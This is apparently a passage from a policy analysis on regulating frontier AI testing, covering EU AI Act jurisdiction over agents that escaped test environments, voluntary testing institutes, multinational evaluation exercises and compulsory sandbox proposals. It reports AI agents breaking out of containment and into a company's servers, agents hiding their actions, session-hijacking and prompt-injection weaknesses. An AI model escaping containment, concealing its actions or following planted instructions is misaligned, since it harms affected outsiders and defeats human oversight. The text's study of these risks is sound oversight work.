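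### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The first big trial of these powers concerns the escapes from test environments last summer. In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said the most advanced developers were asked, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models can't break out of (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

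Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that two days later the Commission was still saying publicly that it was assessing the companies' replies.

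The Commission can't fine anyone over the escapes unless it shows that the Act applied to them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question in October, and lawyers disagree about the answer. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks this exemption applies. He told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during development as having gone into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

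The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data and check that the system meets the rules. An agent's accidental break-in at a real company fits this definition poorly, even though it happened in the real world, because Anthropic did not set out to learn how its model behaves on someone else's servers.

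A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. It also told Soares, more broadly, that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. On that view, a developer with a badly isolated test environment could break the law even if nothing escaped. Bloomberg's sources seem to be applying this view when they suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

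A third argument is that a company could bring a model under the Act by using it internally, without selling it to anyone. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, starts from the Act's definition of putting a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Under one of the Act's recitals, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market.

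The Act also exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. Pistillo reads this narrowly by borrowing a distinction from EU chemicals law, which limits scientific research to work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year but lets research aimed at a product run at full industrial scale. On this reading, the exemption would probably cover a small model that researchers train to study deception, but it would not cover a powerful model that helps engineers build the next commercial one.

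The internal research model behind much of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much the Act's coverage depends on facts that outsiders don't have. If OpenAI's staff were already using the model for everyday work in Europe, Pistillo's argument could bring it under the Act. If the company had only been testing it, the testing exemption would probably apply. If engineers used it only in California, the Commission would need another basis for applying the Act, such as showing that somebody in the EU used the model's output. Pistillo treats the question as open.

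The Commission's case is strongest when a company later released the model that escaped, because the provider's duties then extend back to development, and weakest when the model never got past testing. Covering an escape once it affects the EU market is sensible policy, but it is hard to find a basis for this in a law that applies when somebody sells a product or puts it into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on models still in testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including the AI Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, argue that the present rules don't apply to testing and leave Europeans unprotected. Amending the Act would be safer than relying on a court to accept the Commission's reading.

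The answer also affects how useful a sandbox is to developers. If the Act doesn't apply to internal testing, developers can't be fined during that stage and don't need a sandbox to protect them from fines. If the Commission prevails and the Act does apply, large developers would benefit from agreeing on a test plan with the Office beforehand. They would then want the sandbox to cover models as well as systems, which would require another amendment.

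### Institutes that test by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have so far worked mainly through agreements with companies. In August 2024 CAISI, then under a different name, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Neither institute can waive a rule, issue a fine or stop a launch. They offer testing but no legal relief, so they run testbeds with government experts.

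Their supporters can point to results. In 2025, CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites on a person's behalf. Combined with another technique, the weaknesses let an attacker take over a user's session in about half of attempts. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. A regulator would probably have needed longer than that just to send a formal letter. Before letting an agent interact with real outsiders, a sandbox authority would want evidence like the British institute's more recent finding about GPT-6 Astra's attacks on simulated ones.

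Government testers can also use classified information that no company has. An official who knows how intelligence services break into a power grid can judge whether a model's plan for doing so would work. The company may be happy to learn that the model is dangerous without seeing the classified reason.

The institutes had also built relationships that the EU lacked. Good relations and a security alliance with Washington can matter more than a statutory right to source code. Europe's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for months over Mythos, while British testers were working with Mythos 5 by the summer.

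But a company can end voluntary access whenever it wants. A developer can offer three days instead of three weeks, leave out its strongest internal model or launch before the testers have finished. If the institute complains in public, it may get less access next time. When the testers find something alarming, they can only advise. The British institute's incident with Mythos 5 shows that government tests can go wrong, so whoever runs a sandbox for such models will need somebody else to check the sandbox's containment.

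A government could combine the two kinds of body, with an institute running the tests and a regulator deciding what to do about the results. The AI Act already allows the Commission to bring in independent experts. But companies may tell the testers less if a bad result can lead to a fine. One compromise would be to agree beforehand on a short list of findings that the institute must report to the regulator, such as an agent escaping its test environment or hiding what it has done, and to keep everything else confidential for a fixed period.

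### Testing the same model in several countries

The British and American institutes belong to an international network that began work in November 2024 with ten members, which did not include China. The other eight were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

For the first joint exercise, British, American and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it made up facts that were not in a text it had to use. They found that small differences in method could change the results. If two institutes in an international sandbox test the same model and one reports twice as many failures, the cause may be a difference in settings, such as how many attempts the model gets at each task.

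In the second exercise, teams tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about matters such as privacy, violent crime and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. How well the safeguards held up varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the reliability of using another AI model to grade the answers. That variation is a problem for a small institute that can't afford human graders. A third exercise in July 2025 tested agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

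Comparisons like these need many prompts. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 12 of 100 prompts in French and 18 of 100 in Korean. That gap could easily be due to chance. The same gap with 1,000 prompts in each language, 120 harmful answers against 180, would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Before a joint trial, the institutes should therefore agree on the smallest difference they want to be able to detect, because that determines how many prompts each has to translate.

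The network lets countries with unequal expertise help one another. For example, even without Britain's computing budget, Kenya's team can discover that a safeguard fails in Kiswahili, which Britain's team might never have checked.

The exercises carried no legal consequences, however, and no member had to restrict a model because another had found a fault in it. The first two also used models that anyone could download, so no company had to share confidential information with ten governments. The most capable models are mostly secret, and some are available only inside the companies that built them. A joint test of one would probably have to take place in the developer's home country, with foreign experts sending in questions and receiving only scores.

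### Proposals for something compulsory

Few proposals would put advanced AI in a compulsory sandbox in the strict sense. Most published designs keep the supervised testing but drop the legal relief, and some are closer to licensing or a shared laboratory.

The closest American bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme, and developers of the largest models would have to take part before releasing them. A developer that released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department could demand code, training data and model weights, and carry out classified tests.

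Such a programme would include even the developer with the most to hide, so officials could compare all the leading models. The department already runs nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has experience with dangerous secrets. But the duty applies only when a model is released outside the company, so a developer could use one internally for as long as it liked without entering the programme. One department could also delay every large developer's releases, and a delay of a few months could take up most of a model's useful life.

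Pistillo notes that California's Senate Bill 53 already requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Developers do the assessment themselves, so the law does not create a supervised trial. A compulsory sandbox could cover internal use, as California's law does, and use outside testers, as the federal bill would.

An international sandbox has to work between governments that don't trust each other. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether each government enforced agreed standards on its own AI developers, and certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified ones. Foreign inspectors would then mostly examine the regulator's work, which they could do without access to model weights. This would appeal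 to countries with secrets to protect, but it depends on the national regulator being competent. A country with five experts might pass an inspection of its paperwork without being able to test a leading model.

Another 2023 proposal, by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, would make a Multinational AGI Consortium the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. The consortium would work in a highly secure facility controlled by its member states, and everyone else would have to stay below a limit on computing power. This would end the race between companies and give every member's experts access to the same model. It would also concentrate enormous power in one institution, and the leading companies and their governments would have to give up their lead before knowing whether others would keep to the limit.

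Benifei has called for a publicly funded "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory in Switzerland. He presents it as a way to build up Europe's AI capabilities, but it could also help with oversight, because experts who train large models are better able to judge other developers' models. Hiring these experts would take years, and the laboratory's staff would still have no right to enter an AI laboratory in California.

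Politicians and companies have recently shown more interest in jointly slowing AI development. Soares reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a pause so that safety research can catch up, that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have backed the idea, and that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, wants to bring the leading developers together to discuss the pace of development. Any agreement would need a way to check that nobody was continuing in secret, which voluntary trials can't provide.

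The United States and China would find this hardest. Each would suspect the other of using inspections to steal model weights, and a rival could use even a list of failed tests to work out how to attack a system. They might also distrust each other's test results. In 2025, CAISI reported that agents based on the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they encountered. Even if the tests were sound, Chinese officials had little reason to accept findings about their country's models from a US government body that also promotes American AI.

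A narrower arrangement might still work, in which each country tests its own models at home, includes some questions from the other side, and reports only agreed totals. Before the test, the host would hand over a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code computed from its weights that reveals nothing about them. If inspectors later computed a different code from a model in use, they would know it wasn't the model the host had tested. Inspectors couldn't use this method to find a stronger model that the host had never declared. For that, they would need to know what each country's largest data centres were doing, and neither government is likely to allow this soon.
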